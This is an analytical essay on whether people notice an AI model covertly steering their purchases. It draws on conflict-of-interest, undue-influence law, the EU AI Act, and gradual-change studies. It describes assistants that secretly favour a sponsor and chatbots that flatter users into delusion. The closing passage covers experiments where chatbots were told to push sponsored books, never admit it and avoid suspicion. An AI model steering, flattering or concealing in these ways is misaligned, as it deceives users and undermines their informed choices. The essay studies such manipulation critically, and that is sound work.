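Sunita Sah, working with Loewenstein and Cain, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make people follow advice they trust less. In some of these experiments, participants chose between two prize draws, and an adviser stood to gain if they picked the worse one. Once the adviser disclosed this, participants trusted the recommendation less but felt more pressure to follow it. Turning it down would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt, and would have denied the adviser a reward they now knew about. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, when the adviser didn't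 know the participant had been told, when participants chose in private, or when they could change their minds later.

Most of those conditions hold for Ana. She buys her kettles in private, she can change her mind after closing the chat, and she has little reason to worry about insulting the software. If the company disclosed the Norvel deal, embarrassment probably wouldn't push her into buying. She could still discount the assistant's advice too little, since she wouldn't know how strong the tilt was. The company could also strengthen the tilt to offset her scepticism, as the advisers did with the coins.

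Not every experiment has found that disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge studies suggesting that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. An adviser who expects clients to check the results, or a regulator to punish exaggeration, has less to gain from exaggerating. But Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is intentionally lying. A doctor with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe in the treatment, which makes it harder for patients to know what to discount. Cain helped run the original experiments and so has a stake in this dispute, but the criticism has some force for an assistant whose every sentence is true.

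### What the mystery clients could compare

Financial advice is a closer parallel to Ana's position, because the advice can be plausible and still serve the adviser. According to *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), by the behavioural research organisation ideas42, conflicts of interest in the American investment industry cost clients $17 billion a year and lower their annual returns by about one percentage point. The law required brokers to give "suitable" advice, which ideas42 calls a vague guideline. A client is unlikely to notice a loss of one percentage point in a year when markets move by fifteen.

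Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to financial advisers in the role of ordinary clients. Washington Monthly's *Think Twice About That Financial Advisor* (2012) adds that the advisers worked in the Boston area. Each auditor presented a scripted investment portfolio. The researchers had chosen the portfolios so that what was good for the client and what was good for the adviser would sometimes diverge:

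| Portfolio the auditor presented | What would serve the client | What would serve the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chases funds that have recently done well | Stop chasing | Keep trading |
| Holds a lot of one company's shares | Spread the money | Move the money into funds that pay fees |
| Holds diversified, very cheap index funds | Leave it alone | Switch to expensive managed funds |

The client with company shares learns little about her adviser's motives, because an honest adviser and a self-interested one would both tell her to sell. The advice on the other two portfolios is more revealing. Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed managed funds with higher fees, even on clients who already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio. The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the mistakes that earned them money.

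Any one of these meetings could have seemed normal. Suppose that honest advisers would tell 30% of clients with index funds to switch, and that commissions raise this to 60%. A conflicted adviser is then twice as likely as an honest one to say "switch". A client who thought there was a one in five chance that her adviser was conflicted should raise that to about one in three after hearing this advice. A researcher who sends 50 auditors with the same portfolio would expect about 15 recommendations to switch if the advisers were all honest and 30 if they were all conflicted. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

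The researcher also has a standard for judging the answers. Financial theory implies that a low-cost, diversified portfolio is hard to improve on, so advice to abandon it needs a special reason, and there is none in the script. A real client might have such a reason. If she has mentioned that she wants to retire early, for example, the adviser can always say that the expensive fund suits that plan.

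The audit is only a limited guide to Ana's case. It showed that advisers favored managed funds, but it couldn't prove that they meant to exploit anyone, since some may have believed those funds were better. The auditors were also new clients, so the audit doesn't show whether a client of ten years would have been more or less likely to notice the bias.

Over a year, Ana collects more recommendations than any single client of a financial adviser does. But 50 conversations give her weaker evidence of a tilt than 50 independent auditors would, because she doesn't know how often an untilted assistant would have recommended Norvel. If Norvel came first in 30 of 50 answers, the reason could be sponsorship, good kettles, or her own habit of asking for brushed steel. Her questions also change from week to week, so she can't hold the client constant as the researchers did.

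A second opinion would supply some of the missing comparison. Clients of human advisers seldom ask for one, partly because it takes time and money and they don't want to offend the adviser they have. Ana could ask another assistant the same question in a minute without offending anyone. But she would need a reason to ask, and the answer would help only if that assistant's company had no deal with Norvel.

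## Undue influence cases in court

A second opinion would help Ana only if something prompted her to seek one. Judges have faced a similar difficulty for more than two centuries in disputes over money that people gave or signed away to someone they trusted. Undue influence is the legal ground for undoing a transaction obtained by abusing a relationship or by improper pressure. Many judgments record who became suspicious, when, and on what evidence.

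### Who noticed, and when

In 1868 a London vicar introduced a 26-year-old woman, Miss Allcard, to an Anglican sisterhood that helped the poor. *Allcard v Skinner* (Allen, 2022) recounts that she joined, took a vow of poverty, accepted a rule of obedience, and from 1871 gave the sisterhood large sums of money and railway stock that she had inherited. She left in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 she sued to recover gifts worth £10,171.

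In *Allcard v. Skinner*, Miss Allcard had known about every gift when she made it, so her claim didn't depend on discovering a hidden transfer. Her faith had changed, and by 1885 she also needed money. She had apparently considered reclaiming the gifts earlier, because The Spectator reported in February 1887 that her first Catholic director had talked her out of it. The trial judge found that there had been no undue influence and that she had acted freely, with advice from her brother, a barrister. The Court of Appeal considered only two gifts of railway stock from 1874. It disagreed with him about the influence, but she still lost because she had waited too long after leaving the sisterhood.

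In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords decided eight appeals involving wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. Seven of the wives claimed undue influence when the bank tried to enforce the security, and the eighth was suing the solicitor who had advised her. A wife about to lose her home has a strong reason to say that her husband pressured her, so the timing of her claim can't show whether she had known about the pressure all along, realised it when the bank sued, or was mistaken. Four of the eight wives won in the House of Lords, at least one of them before any full trial.

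Donald Odorizzi, a Californian schoolteacher, challenged his resignation within months. Police arrested him on 10 June 1964 on charges of homosexual activity. He alleged that he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the school superintendent and his principal came to his apartment, said they wanted to help him, and told him there was no time to consult a lawyer. He said they threatened to fire him and publicise the arrest if he didn't resign at once. He signed on 11 June, the charges were dismissed in July, and in September he asked for his job back. He almost certainly noticed the pressure, but he said he trusted his visitors' assurances. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal held that these allegations, if true, could amount to undue influence, but it did not decide whether they were true.

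In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), an English Court of Appeal case, the supposed victim never complained. Dennis Pritler was a retired teacher who lived alone in Essex. A neighbour, Susan Osborn, found him in distress outside a supermarket in 1998 and began to shop and cook for him. In September 1999, when he was 73 and in hospital, he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money. She received £297,005, almost 92% of his liquid assets, and he died that November.

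Mr Pritler's cousin, Mrs Hammond, and her solicitor grew suspicious afterwards. The solicitor searched the house and was surprised to find no bank or investment papers, and Mrs Osborn told him twice that she had none. He then learned that she had received Mr Pritler's pension arrears. In April 2000 Mrs Osborn's husband, whom she had just left, brought the solicitors documents recording the transfers.

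The students in Novotny and colleagues' study discovered lies in a similar way, mostly through physical evidence or a third party. But the documents revealed missing money and a cover-up, which are different from influence. Mrs Hammond's main argument at trial was that Mr Pritler had never meant to make a gift. If Mrs Osborn had mentioned the money openly at the funeral, the family might never have investigated.

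### The presumption, step by step

Someone who claims undue influence can try to prove actual pressure, such as threats. A claimant who trusted the other party can often rely instead on the presumption of undue influence, an inference that stands unless the party who benefited rebuts it. Lord Nicholls set it out in Etridge, and Hill (2025), in *Undue Influence*, still lists that case among the most prominent authorities. It works as follows:

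1. **A relationship of trust.** The claimant shows that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that the other party had gained ascendancy over her. For some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law assumes influence and hears no evidence against it. Allen adds religious advisers and their followers. Husband and wife are not on the list.
2. **A transaction that calls for explanation.** Lord Justice Lindley's test in Allcard was whether a gift was too large to put down to friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. Without this step, Lord Nicholls pointed out, the law would presume that a child's Christmas present to a parent was the product of undue influence.
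3. **A burden to rebut.** The recipient must now show that the giver acted only after "full, free and informed thought". The greater the disadvantage to the giver, the more convincing the explanation has to be.
4. **Independent advice.** The most obvious way to rebut the presumption is to show that an independent, qualified person explained the transaction to the giver beforehand. If the recipient can't rebut it, the court can undo the transaction.

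In Hammond the defendants conceded the first two steps. The trial judge thought they had also met the burden, because Mr Pritler had suggested the gift himself and considered it for almost a year. The Court of Appeal reversed the judge's decision. Mrs Osborn had never told Mr Pritler how much the investments were worth or how little he would have left. Cashing them in would have brought a tax bill of nearly £50,000, and he had only about £27,000 in cash to pay it. Nobody had advised him about any of this.

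Advice doesn't always rebut the presumption of undue influence. Lord Nicholls observed that a person may fully understand a large gift and still be acting under another's influence. A court therefore has to decide whether the advice had an "emancipating effect", meaning that it freed the person to choose as well as informing her. According to Allen, the authorities disagree about cases where a giver ignores good advice. On one view the presumption can still be rebutted, while on the other it almost never is.

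Some people who most need advice are unlikely to seek it. Miss Allcard's sisterhood, for example, forbade its members to take outside advice without the Mother Superior's consent. The House of Lords addressed this problem for wives who guarantee their husbands' debts by requiring banks to take precautions whenever the arrangement is not commercial, whether or not anyone is suspicious. A bank can usually rely on a solicitor's confirmation that he has advised the wife.

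Lord Nicholls acknowledged that these precautions reduce the risk of a wrong but are not designed to discover whether one has occurred. He thought it impractical to make banks investigate a marriage, and said solicitors usually lack the information to do so. Lawyers for the wives called the existing system of advice a charade because it was often perfunctory and everyone, including the banks, knew it.

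### Why the target need not have felt influenced

A claimant can complete all these steps without ever having felt influenced. Courts ask how the person's intention came about, a question Lord Eldon posed in 1807. In Hammond, Lord Justice Ward quoted a textbook: "The problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence." Someone who relies completely on another person's judgement may feel that a choice is entirely her own. If courts required her to have felt pressure, they would not protect people from the most effective influence, which people don't notice.

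Lord Justice Lindley explained that courts had also set gifts aside without proof of influence for a practical reason, which was that the circumstances could make such proof impossible. Influence of this kind mostly happens in private, and by the time of a trial the giver may be dead, as Mr Pritler was. Some judges add that the rule exists to prevent abuse and does not depend on finding a wrongdoer. Estates Gazette's report of *Pesticcio v Huet and others* describes a later appeal in which the recipient stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing. She lost because the court looked at the relationship and the circumstances of the gift, and didn't need to find a dishonest act.

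This account is in some tension with Lord Nicholls's. He described the presumption as an inference of fact, in which trust plus a strange transaction is evidence that somebody abused the trust. In Hammond, Sir Martin Nourse said that even blameless conduct by the recipient would not defeat the claim. A successful claim means that abuse probably occurred if Lord Nicholls is right, but on Sir Martin's approach it may mean only that the recipient couldn't prove that the giver had decided freely. The judgment in Hammond is therefore poor evidence that anyone steered Mr Pritler, who may have done what he wanted.

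### Signs of haste and California's four factors

Odorizzi had no such relationship with his employer to rely on, so his case turned on the way his visitors had behaved. The California Court of Appeal called undue influence persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It listed seven signs, several of which usually appear together:

- discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time
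- completion in an unusual place
- a demand to finish at once
- extreme emphasis on the dangers of delay
- several persuaders against one person
- no outside adviser for that person
- statements that there is no time to consult one

In one of the court's examples, a real estate broker and four other people arrived at a woman's house at one in the morning and told her that a land deal would collapse unless she signed immediately. The judges also said the school could have acted properly if the superintendent had called Odorizzi to his office during working hours, explained the law, and let him consult a lawyer and decide overnight. They warned that the doctrine doesn't rescue people from bad bargains. A woman who buys a dress on impulse can't return it by claiming undue influence just because the saleswoman used all her wiles.

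Most of these signs indicate haste, which slow steering doesn't require. Ana talks to her assistant whenever she likes, usually at home, and can take a month to choose an oven. Only the lack of an outside adviser clearly fits her, because she has stopped checking other sources. A court or researcher looking for the Odorizzi pattern in her conversations would probably conclude that nothing was wrong.

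A newer Californian test is better suited to slow influence. Section 15610.70 of the Welfare and Institutions Code, which FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* reproduces, defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and "results in inequity". It requires courts to consider four factors:

| Factor | Evidence the section mentions | How it might apply to Ana |
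|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of the victim | Illness, age, isolation, dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known | She depends on the assistant for advice but is otherwise healthy and independent |
| Apparent authority of the influencer | Being a family member, carer, professional or expert | She treats the assistant as an expert |
| Actions or tactics | Controlling access to information, using affection, haste or secrecy, claiming expertise | The Norvel deal is secret and the assistant selects its facts, but it doesn't hurry her |
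| Equity of the result | Financial consequences, and departure from earlier intentions or conduct | She owns decent appliances and may have paid a little too much |

*Undue Influence* (Quinn and Heisler, 2019) explains that judges must consider all four factors, but that not all need be present and none carries more weight than another. The section adds that an unfair result is not enough by itself to prove undue influence. Ana's case is fairly strong on authority and secrecy but weak on vulnerability and harm.

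The reference to earlier intentions helps in detecting gradual steering because it draws attention to how a person chose before the influence began. Someone could compare Ana's purchases with those of previous years even if no single conversation looked suspicious. Adult Protective Services staff in California already have a screening tool based on the four factors, according to the California Elder Justice Coalition's *Undue Influence*.

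### Claims nobody brings and gifts people meant

Reported cases can't show how often people notice undue influence, because every case began with somebody who alleged it. Allen counts five reported English cases on religious undue influence since 1900, and the claimants won all three that courts decided on that issue. That record is consistent with almost any rate of detection. Suppose 1,000 people make gifts under undue influence, 20 of them sue and 15 win. The courts would uphold 75% of the claims, but only 1.5% of the victims would win anything back.

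The missing cases probably differ from the reported ones. Lord Nicholls remarked that the question of undue influence is likely to arise only when a transaction was disadvantageous from the outset or turned out badly. The wives in Etridge faced eviction, Odorizzi had lost his job, and Miss Allcard was short of money. People content with the outcome, as Ana probably will be if her oven works well, have little reason to ask how they came to choose it.

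The presumption can also apply to sincere gifts. In *Hartigan*, an Australian case that Allen discusses, a follower of Hare Krishna gave her family home, worth $87,000, to the founders of a community after reading scriptures about giving. The founders had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching, and agents from outside the community handled the transfer. The judge found undue influence even though he saw no sign of exploitation.

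Allen argues that the presumption works badly for religious gifts in general. A vow of poverty can explain why someone gives away nearly everything, but it isn't an ordinary motive. Few sincere religious gifts therefore escape the presumption at the second step, and the recipient has to prove that the giver acted freely. A devout giver may also see a lawyer's advice as a temptation and distrust it, which leaves the recipient without the usual proof of free choice. Allen warns that former believers could use the doctrine as an unjust "returns policy".

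Chen-Wishart, another legal scholar whom Allen cites, calls *Allcard* a "clean case" because it contains no obvious abuse, but thinks a court should have inferred undue influence if Miss Allcard had sued in time. The law can reasonably accept some mistaken findings of undue influence, since a recipient who expects a very large gift can usually send the giver to an independent adviser first. *Hartigan* is harder to defend, because the recipients lost even though they had discouraged the gift.

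In signal detection terms, the presumption lowers the court's criterion, so judges need less evidence to find undue influence. Courts will therefore catch more real cases but also undo more sincere gifts. They become better at telling the two apart (a higher d′) only if the recipient's evidence, such as a record of independent advice, is more common when the giver acted freely.

### Could the doctrine cover an assistant?

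These cases all concern influence by people, but the doctrine arguably should also apply to the company behind an assistant. Lord Nicholls wrote that relationships are infinitely various and that the question is whether one party placed enough trust in the other. Ana trusts her assistant more than many clients trust their solicitors. If the doctrine exists to protect people when somebody impairs their will, it should not matter much whether the influence came through a person or a product.

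However, Lord Nicholls noted that a bank and its customer don't normally have the required relationship. A court might say the same of a software company and its user, especially if the user knows that the company is a business. In Allcard, Lord Justice Bowen described the rule as a restraint on the recipient's conscience. A court that took this view would need to identify a person or company that benefited, which in Ana's case could be Norvel or the assistant's owner, or both.

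The second step would be a greater obstacle. Lord Justice Lindley said that for a small gift the claimant must prove that the recipient actually used the influence. Ana's kettle is a small, ordinary purchase, and so is her blender three months later. The court in Hammond treated four cheques as one gift, but Mr Pritler had announced a single plan to hand over his investments. Even if a court added up Ana's purchases, it would find an ordinary set of kitchen appliances. A claim would be stronger if an assistant had gradually persuaded a retired man to move his savings into its owner's investment fund, because the total would clearly call for explanation.

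Shifting the burden of proof would help such a user, because the company is likely to hold most of the evidence. Lord Nicholls said that nobody could investigate what passes between a husband and wife at home before she signs a guarantee. Conversations with an assistant, by contrast, can leave a complete record. The company also knows what instructions it gave the model, while Ana has at most her half of the evidence.

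The rule for banks suggests a safeguard that doesn't rely on users' suspicion. A regulator could require an independent opinion whenever an assistant recommends a large purchase from a business that pays the assistant's owner. The opinion would have to come from someone who knows about the payment and has no share in it. Having Ana tick a box to confirm that she had considered other brands would be as much of a charade as the advice the wives complained about.

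### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act addresses manipulation directly and doesn't require a relationship of trust. Article 5(1)(a), as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system also has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

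The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the provision targets AI that manipulates people without their noticing, and that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, but the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. The wider wording matters for Ana because she reads every word the assistant writes, and only the reason for its choices is hidden from her.

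The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission adopted guidelines on it two days later. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes them as non-binding, and DLA Piper (2025) called that version a draft. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are dated 29 July. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The newest bans in Article 5, on AI that creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for breaching them at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum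 fine applies to manipulation.

A regulator can enforce Article 5 even if no user has complained, which avoids one weakness of private lawsuits. But the ban covers only significant harm, so it is narrower than undue influence in English law, where a claimant who proves the influence needn't prove any disadvantage. According to the Act's preamble, harm may accumulate over time, so a regulator could add up a year of small losses, but lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves. Ana's slightly overpriced appliances would probably fall short of significant harm, while similarly biased pension advice could cost someone enough to meet the test.

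## Does gradual change escape notice?

Ana sees one conversation at a time, while a regulator could add up a year of small losses. The worry about her assistant depends on people overlooking a large change if it arrives in small enough steps. The usual illustration is a folk tale about a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it cooks. Experiments published in 2009 seemed to show the same weakness in people, but one of the two researchers has since disowned them.

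### The watchdogs and the jar of pennies

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked people to check other people's estimates. In the first of four studies, 76 participants saw photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money was in the jar. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. The jar always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. For the other half, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Both groups judged the same inflated estimates from round 11 to round 16.

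The paper reports that the gradual group approved far more of them, and that the later studies found the same pattern under other payment schemes:

| Study | What earned the watchdogs money | Approvals after gradual inflation | Approvals after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (76 people) | Approving, with a small risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (74 people, two rounds only) | The same | 43% | 12% |
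| 3 (148 people), half the sample | The same | 56% | 32% |
| 3, the other half | A fixed fee, whatever they decided | 31% | 16% |
| 4 (65 people) | Each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

Even if accurate, most of these figures are weak evidence of whether people noticed the change. In Study 1, a watchdog earned 56 cents for approving a $14 estimate but faced a one in ten chance of being checked and fined $5, an average cost of 50 cents. A watchdog who knew the estimate was inflated could therefore approve it and still expect to come out slightly ahead. Failure to notice also doesn't explain why approvals in the gradual group rose from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, when the estimate had barely changed.

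Study 4 is the best test of noticing because it paid people to be right. The gradual group still rejected 81% of the inflated estimates, so by the paper's own figures most people caught the slow inflation. The reported rounds contained no accurate estimates, so they give a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. Gino and Bazerman conceded that they couldn't clearly distinguish people who failed to notice the change from people who noticed it and didn't consider it unethical.

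These questions matter less now, because the result has not held up. Many Co-Authors is a project in which researchers who published with Gino account for the data in their joint papers. In a statement posted there on 25 February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original results. He has "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stands by them. *Studies published in the 2020s*, part of FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a repeat of Study 1 by Fong and colleagues (2025), which is probably the replication he meant. This one failed replication leaves little reason to believe the original percentages, though it can't prove that the effect is zero.

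Nobody can easily check those percentages against the original records either. Bazerman reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he never had the raw data and doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the results. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, a post by Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023) on the blog Data Colada, introduced evidence of fraud in four papers that Gino co-authored. According to The Atlantic (2024), an internal Harvard investigation concluded that Gino "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in those four papers. Harvard dismissed her in May 2025, and she denies any wrongdoing. The penny-jar paper is not one of the four, so those findings don't show that its data were false.

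### Comparing with the last step or with the start

The reasoning behind the penny-jar experiment doesn't depend on its data. Each 40-cent step was at most 4% of the previous estimate, while the whole rise was 40%. Suppose a watchdog notices only differences of more than 10%. She will miss every step if she compares each estimate with the one before, but if she compares each estimate with the jar, she will object in round 4, when the estimate reaches $11.21.

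Research on vision shows that people can miss a slow change while looking straight at it. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) showed people pictures of scenes in which an object faded in or out, or changed colour, over 12 seconds. Viewers often missed changes that would have been obvious had they happened instantly. They had no reason to keep quiet about what they saw, so the study measured whether they noticed the changes. A slow change lacks the flicker that draws the eye to a sudden one. Anyone who puts the first and last pictures side by side can still find the difference.

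Ana's situation is partly similar. If her assistant switched overnight from four brands to Norvel alone, the break in routine might make her stop and wonder. A change spread from May to October would give her no such moment. But she reads separate answers to different questions over several months, rather than watching a picture for 12 seconds, so she would have to remember the old answers to notice even an abrupt change. The vision experiments can't show how much more a slow pace helps the company avoid detection when memory is already this poor.

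People's standards can also change. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed participants a long series of dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similar shifts occurred when participants judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. Warning participants about the effect, or paying them to resist it, didn't prevent it.

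The dot experiment measures where people draw a line, which is closer to what they tolerate than to what they notice. Its result fits poorly with the worry about Ana, because people became stricter as the thing they were looking for became rare. Gradual steering would benefit from the opposite effect, where people stop counting mildly slanted answers as slanted once slanted answers become common. That effect would shift people's criterion for slant without necessarily changing their sensitivity to it. It would also require someone to judge each answer for slant, as the participants judged each dot, and Ana isn't doing that.

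### Small steps that people take knowingly

Small steps can also persuade people who see every one of them. In the foot-in-the-door technique, somebody makes a small request and follows it with a larger one. In a 1966 experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. About 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject.

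Later studies found much weaker effects on average. Beaman and colleagues (1983) pooled the research and found that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite of the expected one. Dillard and colleagues (1984) also found a small average effect. All of this work measures compliance, and the householders knew about both signs, so their answers can't show whether people overlook gradual change. One proposed explanation for the effect is that people who agree to a small request come to see themselves as helpful. After buying the kettle, Ana might likewise begin to think of herself as a Norvel customer and buy the oven partly for that reason, even if she had noticed how often the assistant mentions the brand.

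The same goes for people's own misconduct. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment by Welsh and colleagues (2015) in which 73 students solved maths problems, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. One group could take 25 cents per correct answer in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. A second group could take $2.50 per correct answer in every round, and a third could take nothing for two rounds and then $2.50. Students whose rewards rose gradually cheated at about twice the rate of the others.

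A student who takes money for a problem she didn't solve knows she is cheating. Welsh and colleagues therefore attribute the result to how easily people justify a small offence, which then makes the next one easier to justify. Their finding is about tolerating one's own behaviour. It comes from a different research team and doesn't depend on Gino's data, but it can't replace the failed experiment because the study didn't test whether people overlooked anything.

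### A spiral without careless reasoning

Someone could object that a more careful person would have done better in all these experiments. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested that objection mathematically in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They simulated conversations between a sycophantic chatbot, which is biased towards agreeing with its user, and a user who reasons perfectly from what she believes about the chatbot.

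In their example, the user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" with probabilities that match her current belief.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Because vaccines are safe, each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to "safe" and a 40% chance of pointing to "dangerous".
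3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks it at random. A sycophantic reply picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and may invent it.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

The share of sycophantic replies, written π, runs from 0 to 1. A naive user assumes that every reply is impartial, so each report multiplies or divides her odds on the falsehood by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. Starting from even odds, that takes 12 more reports for the falsehood than against it (she needs odds of 99 to 1, and 1.5¹² is about 130). An impartial chatbot would produce that surplus in fewer than 1% of conversations.

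The spiral doesn't require lies. Suppose that the chatbot always flatters but reports only true evidence. When the user says "dangerous", it can support her unless both pieces point to "safe", so she hears support for the falsehood 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. When she says "safe", she hears it only if both pieces point to "dangerous", which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time. If q is her confidence in the falsehood, the chance that the next report strengthens it is

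0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

At the start, when q is 0.5, this is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Once q passes about 0.71, it exceeds 50%, and she is more likely to move further from the truth than back towards it. An unlucky early run can take her past that point, after which the chatbot's agreement tends to push her further.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of sycophancy. Even when only a tenth of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent evidence, half of the simulated naive users spiralled. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the rate, but it remained higher than with an impartial chatbot.

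They then warned the user that the chatbot may flatter her. She now estimates how often it does so while also learning about vaccines, and she spirals much less often. If the chatbot invents evidence, she is safer when it flatters her heavily than when it does so moderately, because she soon notices that it always agrees with her. If it only selects true evidence, the pattern is harder to detect, and her risk keeps rising with the level of sycophancy. Ana's assistant is more like this second chatbot, because it never says anything false about a kettle.

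Bayes' rule limits how often a well-informed person can go wrong, so she is in less danger than the paper's title could suggest. If her expectations about flattery are right on average, she will become 99% sure of the falsehood in no more than about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the chatbots she might meet. Chandra and colleagues reasonably reply that even a very small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. The naive user faces a much larger risk because she has a false belief about the chatbot, which can lead her to the wrong conclusion even if she reasons well.

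The model also differs from covert steering in that its chatbot has no target conclusion and would confirm a true opinion just as readily. Chandra and colleagues didn't simulate a chatbot with a hidden target, but their numbers can be used for a rough calculation. If such a chatbot reported true evidence for the false claim that vaccines are dangerous whenever it had any, 64% of its reports would favour that claim from the first round. A naive user would be 99% sure of it after about 43 rounds on average. Looking back over the reports would hardly help her, because 60% of an honest chatbot's reports would favour the claim if vaccines really were dangerous, and she would need hundreds of reports to tell the two rates apart. A single independent source could show her the evidence that the chatbot had left out.

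The simulated user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot and never asks a doctor or reads a newspaper. Chandra and colleagues describe this user, an ideal reasoner, as an upper limit on how well people could resist the chatbot's influence, but a real person with ordinary reasoning and a sensible friend might do better. A real person might also do worse, since the simulated user forgets nothing.

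Real cases suggest that noticing may not be enough to protect people. Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to Chandra and colleagues, the transcripts show that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral into delusion. Journalists sought out these cases because they were extreme, so the cases can't show how often suspicion fails to help.

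### How much of the claim survives

The strong form of the claim is that people miss a bias in advice when it grows slowly but would notice the same bias if it appeared suddenly. The penny-jar experiment came closest to testing this, but it no longer counts as evidence. The covert field experiment by Velez and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because their chatbot argued at a steady rate and they had no comparison group in which it started abruptly.

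A weaker claim is that a slow change lacks the jolt that would otherwise make someone look. This is well supported for vision and plausible for advice. Someone who does look still needs something fixed to compare with, such as the answers Ana could have saved in May. Without a record or an outside source, she might miss even a sudden change if she didn't ask about appliances for a few weeks before and after it. People who worry about slow manipulation may therefore overestimate the importance of its pace and underestimate the importance of having a comparison.

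A user who knows the assistant well could think the comparison is unnecessary. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, argues that slow changes in an assistant are hard to detect because the user's experience may be improving at the same time. As the assistant learns how Ana writes and what she cooks, its answers suit her better, so when it favors Norvel more, she may think it has learned her taste in kitchenware. Yao's argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't test it on users.

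Going slowly also carries a risk for the company, since every extra recommendation gives Ana another chance to notice the manipulation. *On the Highway to Hell* (Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro, 2023) found that people who learn of one immoral act expect the same person to behave immorally again. Participants were told about the first act, so the study didn't test whether they would have noticed it themselves. If people judge assistants in the same way, one clumsy answer in July, such as recommending a Norvel toaster to someone who had asked how to descale a kettle, could lead Ana to recheck the previous two months of advice.

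## Chatbots that steered a single purchase or decision

A clumsy toaster recommendation might lead Ana to review two months of advice, but only if she found it odd. Since 2024, several research teams have tested whether people notice when a chatbot with a hidden goal advises them on a single choice. These participants had an easier task than Ana because all the evidence of steering was in one conversation, while she would have to remember answers from months ago.

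### Five ways to promote an e-book

In the largest of these experiments, Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one book each from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. A fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored", meaning only that a computer had picked them at random. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, so any excess of sponsored choices had to come from the promotion.

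The researchers promoted these books in five ways:

1. Search: an ordinary search page put the sponsored books at the top of the results.
2. Placement in chat: a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and described all of them neutrally.
3. Persuasion: the same chatbot had instructions to push hard for the sponsored book and never admit it.
4. Hidden persuasion: the chatbot also had to keep participants from suspecting anything.
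5. Labelled persuasion: the chatbot pushed hard, but the researchers warned participants about the promotion and put a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.

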